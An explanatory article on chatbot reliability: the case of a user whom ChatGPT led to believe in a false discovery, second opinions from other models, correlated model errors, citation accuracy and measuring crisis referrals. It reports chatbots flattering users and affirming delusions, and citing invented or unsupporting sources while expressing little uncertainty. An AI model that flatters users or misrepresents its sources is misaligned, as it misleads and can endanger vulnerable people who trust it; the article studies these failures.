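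Brooks's best friend thought he might be onto something, and the experts he wrote to almost never replied. Finally, he described the work to Google's Gemini, which he used in his job. Gemini put the chances of its being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks then confronted ChatGPT, which eventually admitted that the discovery was not real. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he is now suing OpenAI.

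### A different model or a fresh conversation

Gemini was a different model from ChatGPT, and it had not taken part in the conversation. The Times ran a test that helps to separate the effects of these two differences. Its reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from Brooks's chat, each of fewer than 20 messages, and asked for the next reply. Wherever in the conversation the excerpt came from, both models answered much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

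This happens because a language model writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it. Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who read the transcript for the Times, compares chatbots to improvising actors who add to a scene. After days of praise for a world-changing discovery, more praise fits best. A new conversation includes the claim but not that history.

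The Times does not report trying ChatGPT in a new conversation, so its test can't show how much the change of model added. A fair comparison would require turning off ChatGPT's memory, because a feature OpenAI introduced in February 2025 lets it draw on earlier chats. Toner points out that a new chat is then not really fresh. Switching to a rival's chatbot avoids this problem, unless the user has discussed the same idea there.

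A fresh conversation removes only the errors that the earlier conversation caused. A model that learned something false in training will probably repeat it in every new chat. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which 53 people asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models hard questions 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80% of the full-size model's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Newer models get more of these questions right, but asking the same model again can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time.

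The choice of second model also matters. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test with an invented user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did not. In that test, someone who switched from the newer ChatGPT to Gemini, the chatbot that helped Brooks, would have got worse advice.

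If a user pastes the whole conversation into a second chatbot, its answer may be swayed by the first chatbot's reasoning or by signs of which answer the user wants. It is safer for users to leave those out and state the claim in their own words, along with the relevant facts. Someone who wants to know whether it's safe to stop taking an antidepressant needs to give the second chatbot the drug, the dose and how long they have taken it, but can hold back the first chatbot's conclusion until the second has answered.

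### Products that ask several models

Brooks had to think of asking Gemini on his own, but some products now consult a second model for the user. In one design, several models answer the same question and the product shows where the answers differ. In another, a second model reviews the first model's draft before the user sees it, much as Ash's second detector checks the first one's flags.

In February 2026, the AI search company Perplexity launched Model Council, a product of the first kind. According to *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*, Model Council sends a question to three models at once, which at launch included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. Another model then writes a combined answer and points out where the three agree and differ. At first, only subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan could use it. CIOL presents it as a way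 to spare users from switching between models and comparing the answers themselves.

Microsoft offers both designs in Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes long reports, and describes them in a blog post, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). In Critique, one model searches for material and writes a draft. A second model checks the quality of the sources, looks for gaps, requires evidence for each key claim and produces an improved report. In Council, one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each write a complete report, and a third model adds a cover letter explaining where the reports agree and differ and what each contributes.

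| Form | Who starts it | What the user sees if the models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a rival chatbot | The user | Two separate answers |
| Perplexity's Model Council | The user, by choosing the mode | One combined answer that notes the differences |
| Microsoft's Council | The user, by choosing the mode | Two full reports and a cover letter |
| Microsoft's Critique | The product, by default | One revised report |

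Critique probably reaches far more people than Council. It runs automatically once an organisation has enabled Anthropic's models, with GPT writing the draft and Claude reviewing it, according to a Microsoft help page. Council users must also select it and belong to the Frontier early-access programme, according to another help page. But someone who gets a report from Critique can't tell what the two models disagreed about.

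The evidence that these products improve answers comes from the companies that sell them. Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields. According to gauravanand's post, Critique scored 7 points higher than Perplexity's Deep Research, the best system in the benchmark's original paper. Its gains over Researcher using a single model were 2.6 points for factual accuracy and slightly larger for presentation and for breadth and depth. The post gives no results for Council.

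An OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, graded those reports, which may have helped Microsoft because Critique's drafts came from GPT, while the Perplexity system ran on Claude. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate rival. The same bias could affect the model that writes Council's cover letter or Perplexity's combined answer.

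### How many errors a second model exposes

Suppose that two models answer a yes/no question and each is wrong with probability p. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong with probability p × p. In practice their errors overlap more than that. The correlation r measures the extra overlap. It is 0 if one model's errors reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same questions. The probability that both are wrong is then:

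p² + r × p(1 − p)

When two models are both wrong on a yes/no question, they give the same answer, so the user gets no warning. Dividing the formula by p gives the share of the first model's errors that the second repeats. The models disagree on the remaining errors, a share of (1 − p)(1 − r). The table applies this to 1,000 questions when each model is wrong 10% of the time.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
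|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 |
| Models disagree | 180 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 |
| Share of the first model's errors exposed | 90% | 45% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 6.0% |

If two models' errors are independent, agreement between the models cuts the user's risk of a wrong answer from 10% to 1.2%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, agreement cuts the risk only to 6%.

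The first model was wrong in half of the disagreements in the table, so a disagreement is a far more reliable warning than a flag from the hypothetical suicide detector. But the user still has to find out which model is right, and the disagreement doesn't help with that because each model is right in half of these cases.

If one model is more accurate, the user has something to go on. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for error rates p₁ and p₂:

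p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the first model is wrong 10% of the time, the second is wrong 5% of the time, and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.5, both are wrong on 3.8% of questions. The second model then correctly disagrees with 62% of the first's wrong answers and is right in 84% of all their disagreements. A user who knew this would do better to start with the second model and use the first only as a check.

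### How similar the models' errors are

Models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another set of questions, which 349 models answered, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

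Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different companies. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link. A user who switches brands may therefore not get a very different model.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models. They corrected for accuracy, because two accurate models often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. After this correction, more capable models still made more similar mistakes.

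Newer studies measured r directly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation between two models averaged 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better, and found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. If both models are wrong 10% of the time, correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 mean the second model exposes about half of the first's errors.

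A less similar second model can be worse in other ways. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and openly available ones. Suppose an openly available model is wrong 20% of the time and a leading model is wrong 10% of the time. The openly available model would expose 72% of the leading model's errors, while another leading model with a correlation of 0.42 would expose 52%. But when the openly available model and the leading model disagreed, the leading model would be wrong only 29% of the time, so the user would have many more false alarms to resolve.

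Gorbett and colleagues also found limited value in mixing model families. They measured the internal activity of 15 openly available models to determine which claims each one accepted as true. With one measurement method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' accuracy mattered at least as much as how different they were.

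Agreement among several models is stronger evidence than agreement between two, at least on exam questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on six of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 530 maths problems. Only four of the six were genuine shared errors, each caused by a convention or rule of thumb that all four models had applied.

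Taking a vote among models can still make the answer worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote discarded a right answer on about 14% of them. A product that shows the minority's answer gives the user a chance to check it.

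Most of these tests are multiple choice, which may make the models look better than they are. When Chen had models answer graduate-level science questions in their own words, all the models in the pool got the same 12.7% of questions wrong. People rarely give a chatbot four options to choose from, so models may fail together more often in ordinary use than on these tests.

Users can catch some shared errors by also asking the opposite question in a new conversation. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. When two models both accepted a false claim in their written answers, both also accepted its opposite 30% to 78% of the time, depending on the test. The method can't catch a model that is consistently wrong, such as one that accepts that 61 is larger than 72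 and rejects that it is smaller.

### What people do with two answers

Even an accurate second opinion helps only if people use it well. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three randomised experiments in which people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's verdict on each review, and the model was right about 15 of the 20. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another person's verdict on every review.

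People who saw a second opinion were less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. In the group whose second opinions usually matched the AI's, people accepted wrong advice 12 percentage points less often and rejected right advice 6 points more often. Over 20 reviews, this avoided an average of 0.6 errors and added 0.9. The overall effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

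By the same figures, such a second opinion would improve people's decisions only if the first AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time. Today's chatbots do better than that on many questions. But the people giving the second opinions in this group were right only about 72% of the time, so a more accurate second adviser could still improve decisions on those questions.

In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the same second opinions came from another AI. This made no clear difference, which suggests that people respond to disagreement regardless of its source. Lu and colleagues think people may have treated each disagreement as a sign that the AI was generally unreliable, without working out who was right about that particular review.

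The third experiment showed the second opinion only to people who pressed a button, which 34% to 39% of each group did at least once. They pressed it only slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. In the group whose second opinions usually matched the AI's, the 31 people who used the button followed wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% among similar people without the option. They did not reject significantly more correct advice. This is promising for optional second opinions, but the result comes from a small group who chose to ask.

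*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), a newer experiment, tested panels of AI advisers. People in Japan predicted someone's income bracket, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They made a first guess, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then decided. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

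In two of the three tasks, people made better decisions with three advisers than with one. In the income task, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers did no better than one in any task. When the five split three to two, the advice did not improve people's first guesses, and some participants said that disagreements confused them.

Unanimous advice was the most persuasive, even when it was wrong. The table shows how often people who started with the right answer kept it when most of a three-AI panel was wrong.

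| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more likely to keep a right answer, which gives products a reason to show disagreements prominently, as Microsoft's Council does with its two full reports. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to professionals, also argues that an AI adviser should preserve disagreement instead of delivering a consensus. If a combined answer mentions the minority view only in passing, users may think the models all agreed. Because models' errors are correlated, panels will be unanimously wrong more often than users are likely to expect.

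These participants had no personal stake in the answer, and the advisers weren't chatbots they had been talking to for weeks. One opposing answer stunned Brooks, but someone more attached to a belief might dismiss it or keep asking until a chatbot agreed.

### How a doctor's second opinion differs

Second opinions in medicine often change the diagnosis. In 2017, Van Such and colleagues reported on 286 patients whom primary care practices had referred to the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. The clinic confirmed the original diagnosis in only 12% of cases, refined it in 66% and reached a distinctly different one in 21%. The patients' own practitioners had wanted help, so the rates would be lower for routine complaints. The study also treated the clinic's final diagnosis as the right one.

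A second chatbot usually works from the same description as the first, so if the patient forgot to mention a drug, both may give the same wrong answer, however different the models are. A second doctor can also examine the patient, order tests and ask about symptoms the first doctor missed. A second chatbot would come closer to this if it asked its own questions before answering.

People's errors also seem less alike than models' errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. These figures compare the size and direction of forecast errors, so they can't be used in the yes/no formula. Doctors who trained on the same textbooks may also make more similar errors than forecasters do.

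A user can combine a second opinion from another chatbot with one from a person. If two chatbots disagree about whether someone can safely stop taking an antidepressant, the user has a specific question to bring to a pharmacist, who can check it against their other prescriptions. The user should still ask before stopping if the chatbots agree, because both may have missed the same thing.

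## Linking answers to sources

Like a pharmacist, a good web page can correct a mistake that several chatbots share, but only if the user opens the link and reads the page.

A man might ask a chatbot how worried he should be about a genetic test that found two copies of C282Y, a gene variant that can lead to haemochromatosis, a disorder in which iron builds up in the body. The chatbot might reply that 28.4% of men with two copies have disease caused by excess iron, compared with 1.2% of women, and add a link. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a sentence with these figures in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* to show how they split an answer into claims they can check separately. They split this sentence into one claim about men and one about women.

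The link can fail him in four ways:

| Question | How the link could fail |
|---|---|
| Does the page exist? | The address leads to an error message, because the model invented it or the page has moved. |
| Does it support the claim? | The page describes haemochromatosis but gives no percentages, or gives only the one for women. |
| Is it a good source? | It is an anonymous forum post, or a study of hospital patients, which would exaggerate the risk for someone who feels well. |
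| Does anyone open it? | The man sees the link, assumes the figure is sound and reads on. |

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates the first three questions and argues that the usual way of displaying citations often answers only the first.

### How a chatbot produces a link

A model that can't search the web writes links from memory and may make them up. In early 2024, Wu and colleagues found that only 40% to 70% of the links from such models opened.

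Most leading chatbots can now search the web before they answer. If the model decides to search, it writes one or more short queries, reads the results, and answers with links to some of the pages. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat ran searches for 14% of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%, so whether a medical answer includes links depends heavily on the product.

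Even after a search, a model can add claims from memory or from a page it read but didn't link to. Amani and colleagues found signs of both, and the claims that no search result supported scored poorly for accuracy. A sentence from memory can appear next to a link to a real page on the same subject, and the user can't tell from the answer that the sentence didn't come from that page.

The other method is to write the answer first and then attach sources. The software searches for pages that resemble the answer and links to the best matches. This finds pages about the right topic, but the model wrote the answer without reading them. For the man with two copies of C282Y, the top result might be a hospital's introduction to haemochromatosis that contains neither percentage.

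### Missing pages and wrong pages

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania collected more than 168,000 links from answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 gave to experts' questions in 32 fields. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that about 8% of the links didn't work. In medicine, one of the worst fields, 17.4% of Claude's links were dead, compared with 7.1% of GPT-5.1's and 5.3% of Gemini's.

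The team also tested ten mostly older systems and found that 5% to 18% of their links were dead. It looked for each dead page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found no copy for 3% to 13% of all links. Rao and colleagues conclude that these pages probably never existed, although some may be real pages that the archive never saved.

A link can also lead to the wrong page. In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok 2, Grok 3 and Gemini. The excerpts were easy to trace, since pasting one into Google brought up the original article among the first three results.

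CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that AI search tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. Some of the failures occurred because publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, but a tool that can't find an article should report that. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, but only 15 of its 200 answers indicated any uncertainty.

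The Tow Center ran each query once, and few people use a chatbot to trace quotations. The tools have also changed since. The 2026 test described next used a different task, and at least 94% of each leading model's links worked.

### Real pages that don't support the claim

Wu and colleagues built an automated test called SourceCheckup to check whether the sources chatbots cite support their medical answers. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages on the Mayo Clinic's website, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum. Five models answered them with sources: GPT-4 with web search, GPT-4 without it, Claude 2.1, Mistral Medium and Gemini Pro. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every page the answer cited. A statement passed if at least one page supported it.

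Between 50% and 90% of the answers, depending on the model, contained at least one statement that none of their sources supported. GPT-4 with search did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported. In a sample of 284 pairs of statements and sources, GPT-4's verdicts on whether the source supported the statement agreed with the majority of three doctors 88% of the time. The broad result is therefore probably sound, although the models tested are now very old.

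A newer test shows that links have improved more than the claims attached to them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations. Software opened each link, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts. The table shows results for seven of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
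|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. Later models have overtaken all four, so the exact figures may not apply to today's products.

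The last column may also be too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the test applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any the model may not have meant it to cover. The relevance judge received only 5,000 characters of each page, and if the support judge had the same limit, it would have missed any evidence further down.

More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two tool calls (steps such as running a search), the pages it cited supported 79% of its claims, compared with 46% at ten calls and 17% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58% over the same range. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a user who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine information from many pages.

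Human judges found similar problems in news answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study organised by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of the answers, such as a missing source or one that didn't contain the claim. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

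The Finnish broadcaster Yle called some of the references "ceremonial citations" because they gave an impression of thorough research but didn't support the claims. Gemini often credited a broadcaster without linking to it. The questions may have encouraged this, since each asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's material where possible. The judges also worked for organisations with a stake in how AI companies use their journalism. The answers date from May and June 2025, and the EBU has said it is looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

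### Poor sources

A page can support a claim and still be an unreliable source. In the EBU study, Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports, and Perplexity presented satire as fact. ChatGPT and Copilot cited a Czech website that the country's military intelligence service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation.

Some poor sources are hard to recognise even for a user who opens the link. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, examined 168 answers about US elections from seven chatbots in 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels for news sources, so it has an interest in showing that people need them.

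A medical source also has to suit the patient. *When fluency outpaces provenance* lists what to consider, including the type of study, its date, the people it covered and the authority of the institution behind it. The most cited sites in Wu and colleagues' test included reputable ones such as the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health. But by a rough count, 85% to 93% of the links went to American sites, whose advice on drugs or screening may not apply in another country.

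*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, finds that no current benchmark tests the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

### Who opens the link

The best data on clicks concern the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 900 American adults who let researchers track their browsing in March 2025. Of their 68,879 different searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. Users clicked a link in the summary on 1% of their visits to results pages with a summary.

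They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for long searches and questions, which may lead to fewer clicks anyway. The 1% figure doesn't depend on this comparison.

Chatbot users may behave differently because a chatbot's links are often the only ones on the screen, but there are few public figures on how often they click. The closest evidence comes from *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), in which 303 people asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person's answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw web addresses that a search had found for the answer, while others saw addresses taken at random from other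 participants' questions.

The citations appeared as numbers, and hovering over a number showed the source's address. Participants did this for only 9.8% of the answers that had citations. The researchers counted seeing the address as a check, so participants probably read the sources even less often.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After Ding and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by only 0.13, which could be chance. Their conclusion that even random citations raised trust is therefore weakly supported.

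People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but checking may not have been the cause, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it. Seeing a random web address did not make people trust the chatbot's later answers less.

If 100 people receive the same false medical claim with a link to a page that would correct it, one of them would open the link at the rate Pew found. The link doesn't protect the other 99, and some of them may believe the claim more firmly because it comes with a source. People who doubt the claim may be the most likely to click, in which case the link helps them, but a confident and well-written answer gives most users little reason for doubt.

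People who do check a chatbot's references may consider only whether the source is reliable. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors described checking references this way and said it gave them a sense of security. But even when an article comes from a respected journal, the doctor has to read it to learn whether it supports the chatbot's claim.

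Search can still help users who never open or even see a link, because the model may write a better answer after reading the right page. Amani and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts with search on and off. GPT-5.3-chat's score for factual accuracy rose with search from 2.81 to 3.50 on a five-point scale, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 3.41 to 3.29.

### Remedies

Since so few users open links, the company's software should open them before the answer goes out. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether an address works, and let them replace any that failed. The share of dead links, which had ranged from 4.9% to 16.0%, fell to under 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse because it kept suggesting addresses that the tool had already rejected. Every product should have this check because it takes few resources, but it doesn't show whether a working page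 supports the claim.

Quoting the supporting passage beside the claim addresses that problem and spares the user a click. The software should copy the passage directly from the page, because a model that writes out the quotation can change it, as Gemini did with words from a Radio France programme. Anthropic offers developers a feature that points to the exact characters in a source document. An accurate quotation can still mislead if it leaves out surrounding text that limits its meaning.

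There seems to be little direct evidence on whether quotations help users catch errors. A trial could give some people links and others quoted passages, include some false claims, and count how many each group noticed.

A product can also mark the sentences that none of its sources support. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for going further by checking each claim in a medical answer separately and correcting it where necessary. Suppose that 30 of 100 statements are unsupported, as for GPT-4 with search, and that a checker is right 88% of the time for both supported and unsupported statements. It would mark about 26 of the 30 unsupported statements, miss four, and wrongly mark about eight of the other 70. That would be useful, provided the label reads "not confirmed by the linked pages" rather than "false", because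 an unsupported statement may well be true.

One reason to show fewer links is that citations were found to get worse as models searched more. Long lists can also include pages the answer doesn't use. In the EBU study, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT in an answer about the Gulf of Mexico's name but used only three, and one of the unused pages was about a mumps outbreak. Users in Ding and colleagues' experiment trusted answers with one citation about as much as answers with five, so a company would lose little trust by shortening the list.

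However, giving fewer links doesn't guarantee better ones. In Rao and colleagues' larger test, Claude gave fewer links per question than GPT-5.1, but a slightly higher share of its links were dead. People were also more likely to check at least one citation when they saw five (59 of 101) than when they saw one (24 of 96). For health questions, a company could have its chatbot search a maintained list of health services and medical guidelines first, and search the wider web only when the list has no answer. Some chatbots take helpline numbers from a directory in much the same way.

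With these remedies, the man with two copies of C282Y would see the sentence that gives the figure for men, quoted from the study, along with the study's date and a note on who took part. If the software found support only for the figure for women, it would mark the 28.4% as unconfirmed, and he could ask his doctor about it without opening any links.

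## Measuring the effect, and what the law requires

A company can easily count how often users see a helpline number, a clinician's name or a link. It is much harder to find out whether those users ended up better off, and few of the new chatbot laws require companies to try.

### What to record

Saltz and Leibowicz list how to measure safety and effectiveness over time among the questions on which AI companies lack agreement, along with how to protect users' privacy when reporting the results. A company could start by recording one figure for each step between need and benefit:

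| Step | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Need | How many people in a sample of all users were at risk, in the judgment of trained reviewers | Looking only at flagged conversations, which leaves out everyone the detector missed |
| Detection | Sensitivity and positive predictive value in the same sample | Scores on written test cases |
| Offer | The share of detected people who got an offer that works in their country | Counting notices instead of people |
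| Uptake | The share of people offered help who called, texted or opened the page | Asking people what they intend to do |
| Contact | The share who reached someone, and how long they waited | Treating every press of a button as a conversation |
| Benefit | Distress and suicidal thoughts days or weeks later, compared with a similar group | Improvement that would have happened anyway |

The sample in the first row has to be large. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15% a week, 10,000 randomly chosen users would include only about 15 true cases, too few to estimate a detector's sensitivity. Reviewers can find more true cases with the same effort by reading many of the conversations flagged by a second detector that flags more readily, plus a small random share of the rest. The company then weights the results to match the whole population.

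The company can see who pressed the call button, but only the crisis line knows whether anyone answered. If each chatbot had its own link or text keyword, the crisis line could report totals without either side sharing a conversation. Coppersmith and colleagues set a similar limit in the ResourceBot study, telling participants that researchers might see which service they selected, but not what they wrote to it.

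The benefit of a referral is the hardest thing to measure. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move towards a crisis and back to stability within a single conversation, so the company needs a comparison group to tell whether the referral made any difference.

### Why the number of referrals says little

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in need use a chatbot in a given week. The system detects 90% of them and offers help to 80% of those it detects. Of the people offered help, 20% take it up, and half of those benefit:

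0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.072

The system therefore detects 900 people and offers help to 720. Of those, 144 accept and 72 end up better off. The company could truthfully announce that it had offered help to 72% of the people in need, although only 7% of those people ended up better off.

The company's count of referrals would be much higher than 720, because it includes false alarms. If 0.15% of users are in need, the 1,000 people in need are among about 667,000 users. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the others, and offers help to 80% of those too, adds about 5,300 referrals. The next table changes one thing at a time.

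| Version of the system | Referrals shown | People helped |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 6,000 | 72 |
| The detector wrongly flags 2% of other users instead of 1% | 11,400 | 72 |
| The system shows each notice three times | 18,100 | 72 |
| Uptake doubles to 40% | 6,000 | 144 |

A worse detector nearly doubles the number of referrals, and repeating referrals triples it, but neither helps any more people. The number stays the same when twice as many people are helped. It would also rise if the chatbot made more of its users suicidal, so neither the company nor a regulator can tell from the total whether a rise is good news.

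### Designing a fair trial

A company that wants to know whether a new referral message works has to compare people who get it with similar people who don't. Random assignment makes the groups similar, apart from chance differences. The software should assign people rather than conversations, because otherwise the same person could end up in both groups.

Both groups should get the crisis line number, because nobody should withhold it from a suicidal person. The trial then tests whatever the company adds to the number. For a fair comparison, the two messages should otherwise match. Koko's did not, because only people in the treatment group had to say how likely they were to use the services.

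**Recorded contact** is better evidence than memory. In ResourceBot's exit survey, 19 people said that the app had sent them the tool, but its logs showed that it had never sent the tool to one of them. Remembering whether you called a crisis line is probably easier than remembering which screens an app showed you. But people who didn't call may say they did because they think they should have.

Finally, the analysis has to include **people who drop out**. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to each group and later asks them whether they used a crisis line:

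| | Old message | New message |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answered the follow-up | 500 | 400 |
| Said they used a crisis line | 200 | 200 |
| Share of those who answered | 40% | 50% |
| Share of everyone assigned | 20% | 20% |

The same number of people in each group reported using a line. Among those who answered the survey, the new message seems to raise uptake by ten percentage points, but this may be only because it annoyed 100 non-users into not answering. The researchers should report the result for everyone assigned to each group, and show how it would change under different assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

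People who drop out of a study often differ from those who stay. Only 44 of ResourceBot's 74 participants completed the exit survey. Those 44 had answered 72% of the short surveys the app sent during the study, compared with 34% for the other 30. The 30 were therefore less engaged, though the two groups' average ratings of suicidal intent were similar. A satisfaction score based only on the 44 probably overstates how satisfied participants were with the tool.

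### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% chance of a false positive. For an outcome that happens to a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-positive rate. The term in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance. Because the difference between the groups is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

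If p₁ is 16.1% and p₂ is 20.5%, the rates in Koko's trial when non-repliers count as non-users, the formula gives about 1,200 people per group. Koko had 1,580 in both groups together, about two-thirds of what it would have needed. The other rates in this table are assumptions:

| Outcome | Comparison group | Treated group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a crisis service | 16.1% | 20.5% | 1,200 |
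| Still has suicidal thoughts after a month | 50% | 45% | 1,560 |
| Attempts suicide | 1.0% | 0.8% | 35,000 |

Studies rarely measure harm itself, partly because few can recruit 70,000 people. Deaths by suicide are rarer still, and detecting the same proportional fall in an outcome a tenth as common takes about ten times as many people.

Even 35,000 people per group is an optimistic estimate for testing a better-worded referral, because it assumes a fall from 1.0% to 0.8%, which would mean preventing a fifth of all attempts. Suppose the new message raises uptake by 4.4 percentage points, as in the first row, and using a crisis line halves a person's risk of an attempt. The message then lowers the risk only for those extra 4.4% of people, so the rate across the whole group falls from 1.0% to 0.978%. Detecting that fall would take about 3.2 million people per group.

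A company with a billion users might be able to enrol that many people, but it would not learn about most attempts, because people seldom report them to a chatbot. Researchers could link the trial to hospital records with participants' consent, but those who agreed might not be typical.

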